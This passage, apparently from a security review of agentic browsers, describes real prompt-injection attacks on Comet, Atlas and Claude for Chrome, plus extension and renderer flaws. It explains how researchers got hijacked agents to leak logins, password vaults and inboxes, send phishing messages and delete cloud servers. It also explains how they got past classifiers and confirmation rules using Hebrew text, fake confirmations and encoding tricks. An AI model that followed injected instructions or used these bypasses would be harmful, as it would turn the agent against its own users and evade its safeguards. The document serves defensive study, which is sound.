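On the other hand, the test pages may have made some products look less safe than they are. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks, and Chrome's agent is supposed to ask the user before it visits one. Pages about Alice's pets would not trigger either protection. The researchers also switched on a Claude setting called "Act without asking", which lets it carry out plans without asking the user to approve each one.

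### How the companies responded

Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call "thoughtful responses". OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity declined it too, according to the University of Washington's later account, and Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. (The FAQ that Roesner and Kohlbrenner updated in April lists Firefox both as declining and as not replying, which is presumably a mistake.)

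OpenAI's reason is hard to reconcile with the paper, which describes the Atlas attack as a full proof of concept. Data from one origin reached a server belonging to another, which is good evidence that the browser would not stop a hijacked agent. Because the injection was simplified, the attack is weaker evidence that a real attacker could hijack Atlas. OpenAI's objection is reasonable as a point about how well the model resists injection, but it doesn't address the finding about the browser.

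In the paper, the researchers recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Their FAQ recommends only caution, but warns against Claude for Chrome in particular because it can run scripts in pages. That warning is about how much damage a hijacked Claude could do. In the tests, Claude refused the simple injection, while Atlas followed it.

Microsoft partly funded the research through gifts, and its browser was among those the FAQ describes as more limited but more secure. However, the paper singles out Copilot's free access to tabs.

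### Changes since the tests

The table's row for Edge is out of date. The Copilot that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested responded that it could not control pages. Microsoft had already begun letting a small group of users test an agent that could, according to its *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025). Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* now clicks, types and navigates for Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States. A limited preview for companies followed in May, according to Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026).

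With this feature, Copilot can read the tabs open in the user's window and act on sites where the user is signed in. It therefore has both abilities that cross-tab theft requires, which it did not have in the audit. Microsoft has barred Copilot from using saved passwords, and under the recommended setting Copilot asks before working on unfamiliar sites. The FAQ's favourable assessment of Edge dates from April and does not cover how well these restrictions work.

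The audit tested only Macs, but Sood (2026), in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*, reported in August that paying subscribers in the United States could also use Gemini's auto browse on Android phones.

Anthropic added permission prompts for sensitive actions to its extension in May, after a separate report by the security firm LayerX. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* reports that LayerX bypassed the prompts within three hours by forcing the extension into "Act without asking" mode.

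A few weeks after the tests, OpenAI updated Atlas to make Agent Mode more persistent with tedious tasks, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. OpenAI later shut down Atlas, the only product on which the researchers completed an attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to OpenAI cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic. Roesner and Kohlbrenner have published their test pages, so anyone with two web domains can run the same tests on Atlas's replacements.

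## Hijackings demonstrated on real products

Roesner and Kohlbrenner worked out what a hijacked agent could reach, but mostly left open whether an attacker could hijack it. Other researchers have built complete attacks on products then in use. In nearly all of these attacks, the user does something ordinary, such as asking for a summary or accepting a meeting, and the agent then follows instructions hidden in text from a stranger.

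A working attack proves that someone could hijack one version of a product on the day of the test. It doesn't show how often the same text would succeed, since researchers publish the version that worked and rarely count the failures. Most of these researchers also have a commercial interest. Brave makes a rival browser, and LayerX and Zenity sell security products. The most convincing cases are therefore those that the product's maker confirmed.

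| Target | Where the attacker put the instructions | What the user did | What the agent had access to | What the agent did for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (Brave) | A Reddit comment | Asked for a summary of the page | Signed-in Gmail and Perplexity accounts | Posted a login code on Reddit |
| Comet (LayerX) | A link | Clicked the link | The assistant's memory, Gmail and Google Calendar | Sent encoded data to the attacker's server |
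| Comet (Zenity) | A calendar invitation and a web page | Asked Comet to accept the meeting | Files on the disk | Opened a web address containing a file's contents |
| Comet with 1Password (Zenity) | A calendar invitation | Asked Comet to handle the meeting | An unlocked password vault | Opened a web address containing passwords |
| Atlas (Zenity) | A comment on X and a web page | Asked to sign up for a newsletter | WhatsApp Web | Sent phishing messages to every contact |
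| Atlas (Zenity) | A comment on X and a web page | Made a similar request | An Amazon account | Had goods sent to the attacker's address |
| Claude for Chrome (Zenity) | An email | Asked for a summary of recent emails | Scripts running in signed-in pages | Sent the inbox to the attacker's server |

### A Reddit comment and a one-time code

Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at Brave, found the earliest of these in July 2025, when Brave was developing its own agent and looking at how competitors had built theirs. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib trace the flaw to how Comet handled a request for a summary. Comet sent part of the page to the language model without marking which words came from the user and which from the page.

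In the demonstration, the attacker's instructions are in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user opens the thread and presses Comet's summary button. Comet then does the following without further input:

1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads their email address.
2. It asks Perplexity to send a one-time login code to that address.
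3. It opens Gmail, where the user is signed in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker can now log in to the victim's Perplexity account. Because the user was already signed in, step 2 needed a way to reach a fresh login page. The attacker's instructions used Perplexity's address with an extra full stop at the end. Browsers treat this as a different host name and keep host names separate to protect users, so the existing login did not carry over.

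The stolen data left through Reddit, the site the user was already reading, and never went to a server the attacker owned. A rule limiting the agent to the sites involved in its task would therefore have stopped it from visiting Gmail, but not from sending the data out through Reddit. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser needs to be able to open someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete a day later. On August 13, Brave's final test suggested that the hole was closed, though a failed attack shows only that one wording has stopped working. Brave published the details a week later. Chaikin and Sahib afterwards added a note that further testing had shown Comet was still open to this kind of attack.

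### CometJacking

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack by LayerX that puts the instructions in a link, so it needs no hostile page. According to LayerX's *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?*, opening the link was enough to expose sensitive data that the user had shared with Comet, such as an email it had rewritten or an appointment it had scheduled.

A web address can end in a query string, a list of named values that a program reads as input. Comet interpreted part of this string as a request to its assistant. LayerX found that if Comet did not recognise the value named "collection", the assistant consulted its memory instead of searching the web. In its tests, LayerX also reached Gmail messages and Google Calendar invitations through services connected to Comet, according to a news report that Schneier quotes in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*.

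Perplexity had checks meant to stop private data from leaving. LayerX got past them by having the assistant first convert the data to Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can reverse the conversion, but the checks evidently did not recognise the encoded data as private.

CometJacking doesn't quite fit the definition of indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives in place of the user's request, not in content the agent comes across while working on a task. A model trained to ignore instructions in web pages would therefore still follow it. This also makes the flaw easier to fix by conventional means, since a browser could show the user any request that arrives in a link and wait for approval.

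The accounts differ on how much the victim has to do. The report Schneier quotes describes a scenario with no user interaction, while LayerX says the user clicks the link or another page silently redirects them to it.

Perplexity disputed that there was a problem and marked the other company's report "not applicable", according to *CometJacking attack tricks Comet browser into stealing emails*. It responded quite differently to the next attack on Comet.

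### A calendar invitation that opened local files

On October 22, 2025, researchers at Zenity Labs, the research group of Bargury's company, reported that they could make Comet send them files from a user's computer. Their *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, describes the attack step by step.

When the researchers asked it to, Comet's agent opened "file" addresses and moved between folders on the disk. The agent therefore already had this access, so the researchers only had to get it to use that access for someone other than the user.

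The demonstration used two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. The attacker sent the victim an invitation to a job interview. Its description began with a plausible agenda and the interviewers' names, followed by many blank lines and then the attacker's instructions. A person would have had to open the description and scroll down to see the instructions, but an agent that accepts a meeting for its user reads the whole description.

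The researchers made the hidden text look like text Comet normally acts on. Comet turns each page into a list of clickable elements, each with an identifier, so they wrote a fake button in the same style. They had also extracted Comet's system prompt, the standing instructions that Perplexity gives the model, and seen the format Comet uses for reminders to itself. They copied that format to tell the agent that the calendar's "Yes" button was broken and that accepting the meeting would involve opening links and files.

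The fake button sent Comet to the attacker's website. A keyword in the text made Comet open the site in the background, so the user kept looking at the calendar. The instructions on the site were in Hebrew because the researchers had found that Comet's safeguards were easier to get past in a language other than English.

On the site, the researchers presented the rest of the task as a treasure hunt. A button for accepting the meeting led to the user's own disk. The agent searched the folders for a particular file and read it. As the "code" that would complete the task, it then put the file's contents into a web address on the attacker's server and opened the address. The researchers never used words like "password", which might have alerted the model. The test file contained made-up credentials.

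Comet showed a warning in one version of the attack, but only after the data had been stolen. In another version, which ran entirely in the background, the user saw no warning.

Zenity calls this a zero-click attack. Security researchers normally reserve that term for attacks that work even if the victim does nothing. Here the victim has to ask Comet to accept the meeting, and answering the invitation by hand would have been safe. The label is fair in the narrower sense that the user clicks on nothing suspicious and approves nothing along the way.

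### Rehearsal and reliability

Zenity Labs tested its calendar invitation on its own copy of Comet, using a range of ordinary requests, and reworded it until it worked consistently. An attacker could do the same and then send the finished invitation to the real target once. This suggests an answer to the earlier objection to the replacement claim, that injections often fail, which matters most to an attacker with a single target and few attempts.

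Zenity says that the success rate can rise this way until the text works "reliably", but gives no figures. It wouldn't take many tests to support the word. If the true success rate were 90%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

so an unbroken run of 30 independent tests would be decent evidence that the rate was above 90%. Without a count, readers have only the videos and Zenity's description.

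Rehearsal helps only if the attacker's copy of the browser behaves like the target's, and the company can change the model or its filters at any time. Zenity itself points out that rehearsing is noisy, so the company may notice someone sending its agent hundreds of variations on the same hostile text.

### Intent collision

Zenity calls the technique intent collision. The agent merges the user's harmless request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan because it cannot reliably tell them apart. In the calendar attack, the user wants to accept a meeting and the attacker wants a file. The broken button and the treasure hunt make opening the file look like a necessary step in accepting the meeting.

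Intent collision exploits the weakness that Willison described. The agent never appears to drop the user's task, and in several of Zenity's demonstrations it went back and finished the task, so the user got what they had asked for. A cruder injection tells the agent to drop the task and do something else, which a filter or a well-trained model might recognise.

Intent collision is a problem for one of the defences that Chaikin and Sahib proposed after the Reddit attack, which was to check each of the agent's actions against the user's request, because the attacker writes the text to make the action look like part of that request. The check would work better if it were given the request and the proposed action without the attacker's explanation of how they fit together. Without the story about the broken button, for example, reading a file of passwords would look unrelated to accepting a meeting.

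### Perplexity's block on local files

Perplexity reproduced the attack and classified it as critical, which it probably would also be under Chromium's guidelines. Perplexity's first fix came 93 days after Zenity's report, more than three times Chromium's target time for fixing critical bugs.

Perplexity fixed this by adding a rule to the browser's code that stopped the agent from opening any address beginning with "file", regardless of the model's output. Users could still open their own files in the browser. Zenity calls a rule like this a hard boundary, because it works the same way every time. A soft boundary depends on a model's judgement, for example about whether a page looks malicious. Perplexity also added a soft boundary by making the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions.

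Four days after the fix, Zenity found a way around it. Browsers display a page's source code when a certain prefix is added to its address, and a local file's address no longer matched the rule with that prefix added. Perplexity issued a second patch on February 11, 2026, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity published the attack in March and stated that it no longer succeeded.

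Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later summary of its work on agentic browsers, reports a second bypass, in which the researchers added an ending to the file's address that made it look like a PDF or a web page. Zenity also disclosed this bypass to Perplexity, but the summary does not mention whether Perplexity has fixed it.

The two bypasses support a narrower conclusion than Zenity's, which is that there is "almost always another way to the same destination" while an agent follows untrusted instructions. Both relied on mistakes in how a filter recognised an address, and programmers know how to deal with those. Perplexity could, for instance, check the address after the browser has interpreted it and before opening it, instead of comparing its text with a pattern. Neither bypass involved persuading the model that the rule didn't apply, which would have been possible with a soft boundary.

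### The password vault

On November 3, 2025, Zenity reported a second use for the same kind of invitation. That September, Perplexity had announced a partnership with 1Password, a password manager whose browser extension fills in passwords. The second part of Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains how Comet could empty the user's 1Password vault and then hand over the whole account.

To sign in to 1Password on a new device, a user needs both a password and a Secret Key, a code that 1Password generates on the user's machine and cannot recover. The Secret Key is good protection against someone who has stolen or guessed the password, but it gives no protection against an attacker working through the user's browser after the user has signed in. In the configuration that Zenity tested, the 1Password extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's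 website.

This time the researchers wrote the whole sequence into the invitation, in a mix of Hebrew and English, as a story about a woman named Alice guiding her assistant. Comet opened the vault, searched for an entry, revealed the masked password and sent out both the username and password in a web address. It then returned to the calendar and reported that it had finished the task.

In a more damaging version, Comet went to the account settings and changed the 1Password password to one the attacker had chosen. The extension filled in the current password. After a password change, 1Password offers an "Emergency Kit" to download, and Comet took the email address and Secret Key from it and sent them to the attacker. The attacker then had everything needed to sign in on another device, and the owner no longer knew the password.

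Some users would have escaped the takeover. A second factor, such as a code from a phone, would have kept the attacker from signing in even with the new password. In companies that use single sign-on, an administrator has to approve a password reset. Neither measure would have stopped Comet from reading entries in the open vault.

Zenity, Perplexity and 1Password did not fully agree on who was responsible for the problem. On November 24, 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, because the attack did not break its encryption or its sign-in process. In January 2026, it nevertheless added two options, which let users turn off automatic sign-in to the website and require approval before the extension fills in a password. The approval request appears in a pop-up that the agent cannot see, so a hijacked agent can't approve it. According to Zenity, the two options together would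 have prevented the attack, but both are off by default.

Perplexity improved its detection of this kind of injection and added a list of sites where the agent may not operate. Adding 1Password's site to that list would also have stopped the attack, but the user or their employer has to do it. Zenity said in a press release that Perplexity fixed the underlying problem before publication. That is fairly accurate for the block on local files, but Zenity Labs is more cautious about the vault, writing that anyone who has not changed the default settings is still exposed.

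### Phishing through WhatsApp from Atlas

Zenity presented its largest set of results on August 5, 2026, at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports a total of more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The attack that drew the most attention used OpenAI's Atlas.

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes Atlas as the most hardened agentic browser the group had tested. It could not open local files or services on the user's computer, and it had several layers of checks. Atlas was also the only product that followed the simple injection in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's audit. These findings can both be true because the audit used a harmless page, while Zenity tried to make an agent act plainly against its user's interests.

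The attacker leaves a comment under a popular post on X. The user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment sends the agent to the attacker's site. On Comet, a page that spelled out the instructions had been enough to hijack the agent, but Atlas flagged such a page as a hacking demonstration and refused to continue. The researchers then worked through four defences, most of them classifiers, programs that sort text or actions into categories such as safe and suspicious.

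| Defence | What it was supposed to catch | How Zenity got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Page classifier | Pages that look malicious | Spread the instructions over a long page |
| Prompt-injection classifier | Wording typical of injected instructions | Wrote the instructions in Hebrew |
| Sensitive-site classifier | Visits to sites like WhatsApp that the user had not intended | Presented the visit as part of the newsletter sign-up |
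| Rule in the system prompt | Messages sent without the user's confirmation | Wrote the confirmation in advance, as if the user had given it |

The researchers found the weakness in the page classifier by accident when they moved from a laptop to a desktop computer with larger screens while building the site. They noticed that Atlas was more likely to carry on when the screen was small. Atlas was judging the page one screenful at a time, so if each screenful contained little enough of the attacker's text, none of them looked bad.

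The third defence, which at first seemed impossible to bypass, stopped Atlas from opening WhatsApp Web. A ribbon in the browser window turned red and the agent stopped without explanation. But Atlas did act if it was already on WhatsApp or opened a WhatsApp link in a new tab. The researchers concluded that the browser was assessing whether the user wanted the visit, so they gave it stronger apparent evidence that the user did.

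To get past the last rule, they presented the task as a test in a copy of WhatsApp with no real users. Atlas then opened the real WhatsApp Web, read the contact list and sent a message to every contact. The ribbon was red the whole time. The agent was using the account just as its owner would, so the attack did not involve a flaw in WhatsApp, and the app's encryption was irrelevant.

According to Gulf News, the message invited each recipient to sign up for the same newsletter, so the attack could spread from one user to the next, which would make it a worm. It could only spread this way if a recipient also asked a vulnerable agent, signed in to WhatsApp Web, to do the sign-up. For most recipients, it would have been an ordinary phishing message from someone they knew. Zenity Labs describes messages reaching the first victim's contacts but no further spread.

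### The order that Amazon's assistant placed

In a second attack on Atlas, the researchers used the same methods to send the agent to Amazon, where the user was signed in. The agent put goods in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it stopped at the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get it to click the button, without success. They concluded that OpenAI had written this limit into Atlas's code.

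Amazon's site has an AI shopping assistant, Rufus, which can place an order from the cart. The researchers had Atlas ask Rufus to complete the purchase. Rufus placed the order, which was for a tablet, but then described it as an Xbox that would arrive on Monday.

Rufus carried out a request from a signed-in customer's account and could not detect that an agent had typed it, so nobody had to hijack Rufus itself. Both systems were confused deputies, because the agent had been hijacked and Rufus acted on the agent's request.

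Zenity presents this as a hard boundary that held while the attack went around it. The limit on the button did hold, but OpenAI presumably wanted to prevent purchases the user had not approved, and Atlas helped to make one. Limiting one button works only if that button is the only way to place an order, and OpenAI does not control what Amazon adds to its site. Amazon could have closed this route by having Rufus require the customer to confirm the order outside the browser, for example on a phone.

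Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on January 11, 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report in February and described "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". The two companies disagree about whether the attacks have been fixed. Zenity Labs writes that there is no patch and cannot be one, because the whole purpose of an agent is to read content and act on it. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also lists the findings as unpatched. But an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue", and that the same protections cover the browser in the new ChatGPT app, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*.

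These statements may be compatible. An update could have stopped Zenity's particular pages from working while leaving the model able to confuse a page's instructions with its user's. Zenity's timeline ends with OpenAI's reply in February and lists no later test. OpenAI shut Atlas down four days after the presentation, so the useful test now would be to try the same methods on the ChatGPT app.

### One email to Claude for Chrome

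Claude for Chrome refused the audit's simple injection, but a month before those tests began, Zenity had reported a more elaborate one that worked. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* explains how one email led to the theft of a whole inbox.

The email appeared to be a coffee invitation from someone named John. The researchers had added hidden text, an image containing instructions, and a fake conversation between Claude and its user. When the victim asked Claude to summarise their latest emails, Claude treated the fake conversation as real and followed its instruction to run a script. At first, this script was harmless and displayed a message box.

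Claude refused to run anything more ambitious, including disguised code and scripts that read the page's content or contacted other servers. So the researchers published a software package under the name of a common tool that generates random identifiers, on a site whose address resembled that of a well-known package source. Claude saw a short request to load the package and produce an identifier, and it judged only that line of code, not the code the line loaded. The package produced an identifier, but it also ran the attacker's code in the signed-in page.

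With this method, the researchers copied the text of the victim's emails to their own server, and Claude still delivered the summary. They also shared every file in the victim's Google Drive with their own account. Changing the password would not have ended that access, because the sharing permissions are set on the files. An attacker can therefore use an injected instruction to gain access that continues after the task ends and the instruction stops working.

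The researchers then took over the victim's accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai, much as in the Reddit attack on Comet. They started a login or password reset from outside the victim's browser, and the script inside it collected the code that arrived in Gmail. For Slack, a second copy of Claude, running on the researchers' own server, went through the sign-in page. The page included a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, which Claude solved after the researchers told it the puzzle was fake.

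Zenity says that the attack worked both when Claude acted without asking and in the safer mode, "ask before acting". In the safer mode, Claude asks the user to approve a plan listing the sites it will visit, but it could run scripts without approval. The theft from Google Drive did require approval, because the injected text got Claude to add Drive to the plan. An attentive user might have wondered why Claude needed Drive to summarise some emails.

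Anthropic did not treat any of this as a vulnerability to fix. It closed the first report on January 27, 2026 as "Informative", a label for reports with useful information that need no immediate action. HackerOne, which handles such reports for Anthropic, closed the second as a duplicate of the first, and Anthropic added that the second report was not eligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity wrote in August that the risks persisted, but Anthropic had introduced new permission prompts in May, and Zenity does not say whether it repeated the attack with them in place.

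### Services on the same computer

Zenity also found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer itself, as a complete exploit chain can. None of the attacks described so far did this. Many developers run programs on their own machines and operate them through a web page that only the same machine can reach. Some of these programs can execute commands, so an agent that can open the page and type into it can run commands too, even if its maker never gave it a tool for doing so.

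Zenity reports that it took full control of a computer by having Comet use Ollama and Open WebUI, two programs for running language models locally. Comet opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Zenity did the same with Gemini in Chrome through a Jupyter notebook, a tool for writing and running code on a web page. It also used Microsoft's Edge to corrupt a database through pgAdmin, a database management program.

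Google and Microsoft had tried to stop their agents from opening local pages, but Zenity says it quickly got around both blocks. Chrome's Local Network Access permission is aimed at websites, but an agent that opens a local page in a tab is doing something users are allowed to do.

These results weaken the argument that injection is a poor substitute for an exploit chain when the attacker wants to run code, but only for some victims. The attack works only if the user is running a suitable program, which is common among developers and rare among everyone else. An exploit chain against the browser has no such requirement. Zenity's summary also reports the outcomes but not the steps or the companies' replies, so the evidence is thinner than for Comet's file theft or the attacks on Atlas.

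### False entries in the browser history

Zenity also carried out an attack similar to the memory poisoning that the audit only described. It used the browser's history, which some agents read to learn about their users. Zenity reports that one click, by the user or the agent, lets an attacker add false entries through a 16-year-old browser feature. The agent later reads the entries and treats them as facts about the user.

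The consequences depended on what each agent could do. Gemini deleted running servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. Edge leaked the user's entire browsing history. Atlas added the attacker to a private GitHub repository, which gave them lasting access to its source code. In milder versions, the planted entries led agents to recommend whatever the attacker had chosen.

In most of Zenity's other attacks, the agent has to encounter the hostile text during the task. In this one, the user may have closed the attacker's page long before, so a filter that inspects only the current page would not detect the attack. The false entries stay until the user clears the history by hand.

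## Software flaws that hand over an agent's permissions

Zenity's attacks worked because a model treated a stranger's text as part of its user's request. An attacker can sometimes get an agent's permissions without that mistake by exploiting ordinary bugs in the code that connects the agent to the browser. Programmers can fix these bugs in the usual way. Some are useful only to an attacker who already has a memory-corruption exploit, which complicates the claim that prompt injection replaces such exploits.

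### Chrome's Gemini panel

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a bug of this kind in Chrome. The bug, CVE-2026-0628, let a browser extension take over the side panel where Gemini runs.

The extension needed only a common permission, which lets it intercept and change traffic between the browser and websites. Ad blockers use this permission to block requests for adverts.

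Gemini's panel displays the same web app that anyone can open in an ordinary tab. Chrome intentionally lets an extension with this permission alter the app in a tab, which allows the extension to run its own script there. The script gains no special abilities, because Chrome treats the app in a tab like any other website. In the panel, however, Chrome lets the app read local files, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone so that Gemini can carry out more complex tasks. Chrome failed to stop extensions from altering the app in the panel, so an extension's script could use all of those abilities too.

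In its report to Google, Unit 42 demonstrated that an ordinary extension could do the following:

- turn on the camera and microphone without asking the user
- read files and folders on the computer
- take screenshots of any site that uses https
- display a phishing page inside the panel, which users have good reason to trust as part of the browser

The user only had to click the Gemini button. The attack didn't send the model a prompt, so a model that ignored every injected instruction would not have stopped it.

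The attacker did have to get an extension onto the victim's browser first. That is a real obstacle, but Unit 42 points out that attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and then sent malicious updates to people who already had them. (Palo Alto Networks sells a browser that it says prevents this kind of attack.)

Unit 42 reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and Google fixed it in early January, about ten weeks later. The flaw was rated High, and Chromium aims to fix flaws with that rating in under 60 days. In principle, Google only had to keep extensions out of the panel, without removing any of Gemini's abilities.

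### Extensions that gave Claude orders

Claude for Chrome is an extension that accepts some requests from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. In May 2026, LayerX disclosed a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. According to AI Central, Claude's extension accepted requests from any script running on the claude.ai origin, without checking whether the script was Anthropic's or came from another extension. An origin identifies the site a script is running on, but not who wrote it.

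LayerX built an extension that declared no permissions. It had Claude find a file labelled "Top Secret" in Google Drive and share it with an outside address, summarise private Gmail messages, and then delete the evidence. Hackread's *ClaudeBleed Vulnerability Lets Hackers Hijack Claude Chrome Extension to Steal Data* adds that such an extension could also send emails. The model still had to act on the attacker's instructions, but they reached it through a channel meant for legitimate requests. Anthropic's patch added permission prompts, which LayerX bypassed within three hours.

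Two weeks after that disclosure, another firm, Manifold Security, reported a related flaw. Browsers mark a person's click as trusted and a click simulated by a script as untrusted. TechRadar reports that Claude's extension did not check this mark before starting one of nine predefined tasks. Any extension that could run a script on claude.ai could therefore start those tasks with a simulated click.

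The forged click is a much weaker attack than ClaudeBleed. The attacker can only choose from the nine tasks and cannot write a prompt, according to IT-Branschen. One task involves Gmail, but The Hacker News (2026) reported that in the default mode the user has to click an approval box before Claude reads anything. TechRadar gives the flaw a severity of 7.7 out of 10 with the default settings and 9.6 if the user lets Claude act automatically. Anthropic acknowledged the report on May 22, but Manifold said the flaw was still there in a version released on July 7.

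Other companies' agents may have similar weaknesses. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) lists Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon alongside Claude as targets of another attack by malicious extensions.

These flaws matter most when an extension has few permissions of its own, because it can use the agent's instead. Users and app stores have less reason to suspect an extension that requests few permissions. An extension with permission to read every site can already steal much without an agent.

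### Forged messages from a hijacked renderer

Lee and colleagues studied an attacker who has no extension on the victim's computer but has used a memory bug to take over a renderer. They found that an agent can make control of the renderer useful to the attacker, even though site isolation is supposed to make it nearly useless.

The study covered two open-source browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions. Most of the extensions came from a Chrome Web Store search for "AI agent" in October 2025, and the rest were popular on GitHub. The study left out closed-source browsers such as Atlas and Comet, which are much harder to analyse, so its results don't show whether those products had the same flaws.

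An agentic extension usually has three parts. The user types requests into a task panel. A background script sends the requests to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. A content script, which the extension inserts into each web page, reads and changes the page.

The task panel and the background script run in their own process, separate from hostile pages. The content script has to run in the renderer with the page. It needs to send the page's text to the background script, so the browser gives it a message channel.

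A page's own scripts normally can't use that channel. They share a process with the content script, but the browser isolates them from it and gives the messaging functions only to the content script. This separation applies only within JavaScript. An attacker who exploits a memory bug can run code below that level and use the renderer's messaging system directly.

In what Lee and colleagues call the malicious prompt injection attack, the hijacked renderer sends the background script a message in the format that the task panel uses for a new task. The script treats any such message as coming from the panel, so it passes the text to the model as the user's request. The agent then carries out the request on whatever sites the user is signed in to.

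The browser process would block a request from the same renderer for another site's cookies. It accepts the forged message because content scripts are allowed to message their own extension.

A second attack steals data the agent has stored on the computer. By default, a content script can read its extension's local storage by asking the browser process. The browser process checks that the renderer making the request contains the extension's content script. The renderer for the attacker's page does contain it, so the browser process hands over the data. This often includes the user's conversations with the model and an API key, a secret code that an attacker can use to access the user's account with the model's provider at the user's expense.

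| Product | What a forged prompt could make it do | What the attacker could read from storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobrowser | Read pages, click, type, navigate, consult chat history | API key, chat history |
| Eko | Read pages, click, type, navigate | API key, chat history |
| BrowserOS | Read pages, click, type, navigate, consult chat history | API key |
| Magical | Read pages, navigate | Name, email address |
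| Bardeen | Read pages, navigate | Name, email address |
| HARPA AI | Read pages, consult chat history | API key, chat history |
| Vibe | Read pages, consult chat history | API key |
| Sider | Read pages | API key, email address, chat history |
| WebPilot | Nothing | API key, chat history |

The paper's abstract describes all nine products as vulnerable to "these attacks", which is slightly too strong. The attacks exposed stored data in all nine, including WebPilot users' API keys and conversations. But the forged prompts failed against WebPilot because it only reads and summarises particular pages, so it had no powerful actions for an attacker to trigger.

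HARPA AI kept its data in storage that the same-origin policy protects, so a content script could not read it directly. But its developers had also written a message channel that returned the stored entries to any content script that requested them, and a hijacked renderer could use the same channel.

### Two complete attacks

Lee and colleagues combined these pieces in two demonstrations. In the first, the user had signed in to a test copy of HotCRP, a site that academic conferences use to collect papers. BrowserOS loaded the attacker's page, which forged a prompt with five steps. The agent went to HotCRP, downloaded the user's unpublished paper, opened the file, summarised the abstract, and visited the attacker's site with the summary in the web address.

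The second demonstration used Nanobrowser and both kinds of attack. The attacker's page first read the user's stored conversations, which showed that the user had opened a job posting and asked for suitable candidates. It then forged a prompt telling the agent to email a chosen person about recruitment and include a malicious link. Nanobrowser wrote the message, opened Gmail and sent it from the user's account. A recipient would have had little reason to doubt the email, since it came from the sender's real address and matched what the sender had been working on.

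In both attacks, the background script presented the attacker's text to the model as a user's request, so the attacker didn't have to persuade the model that it was one. The attacker apparently doesn't have to wait for the user to give the agent a task either, since the researchers only enabled each agent and visited the hostile page in their tests.

### How many bugs the attack needs

The attacker still needs at least one memory bug to run code in the renderer, but no longer needs a sandbox escape.

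To show that the attacks worked in practice, Lee and colleagues ran all nine products on Chromium 130, an older version with known vulnerabilities. They needed two of these vulnerabilities to take over the renderer. One let them bypass the V8 sandbox, a barrier inside Chrome's JavaScript engine that limits the damage from memory errors there. They never had to break the separate sandbox around the whole renderer. A real attack therefore needs at least one memory bug, and may need two bugs just to take over the renderer.

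Lee and colleagues argue that such bugs are common enough to make the threat serious. They count 295 publicly listed vulnerabilities in Chrome between January 2023 and December 2025. Based on the monthly rates they give, more than 200 of these were memory-corruption bugs, and at least 18 let an attacker run code in a renderer.

Those figures cover bugs that became public, usually along with a fix. The paper's reviewers accepted it for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy but noted that an attacker would have to find or obtain an unpatched bug. That objection is fair for the seven extensions, which run in whatever browser the user has, often an up-to-date Chrome. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers lag behind on Chromium's patches, so the objection is weaker for them.

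The reviewers also questioned how new the method was. In 2023, Young Min Kim and Byoungyoung Lee (a co-author of the later paper) had shown that a hijacked renderer could forge messages from ordinary extensions to reach their storage. The technique is similar, but the consequences are worse with an agent because a forged message can trigger almost any action on any site, whereas most older extensions do one job on one site.

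### Forged prompts compared with injected text

Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary indirect prompt injection on two of the products. They took 100 tasks from WebArena, a collection of web tasks for testing agents, and planted instructions in the pages to visit a particular address. BrowserOS followed them 89% of the time and Nanobrowser 52%. Planted instructions that called for several actions in a row consistently failed, whereas agents given the forged prompts completed sequences of five and six steps.

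An agent that receives a forged prompt has no other task to return to, whereas one that reads an injected instruction still has its user's task and may return to it after a single detour.

Injected text can still make an agent carry out a long sequence of actions, as Zenity's calendar invitations and web pages did on Comet and Atlas. Lee and colleagues used a standard program to generate their text, with some changes to get around the way BrowserOS marks page content as untrusted. Zenity's researchers wrote theirs by hand and revised it until it worked. An attacker who forges a prompt avoids that work but needs a memory exploit.

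### BrowserOS after the report

BrowserOS's developers responded to the report and, according to Lee and colleagues, addressed the issues in it. But they also changed BrowserOS's design in a way that created a worse version of the same problem. The other developers had not replied when the paper was finished.

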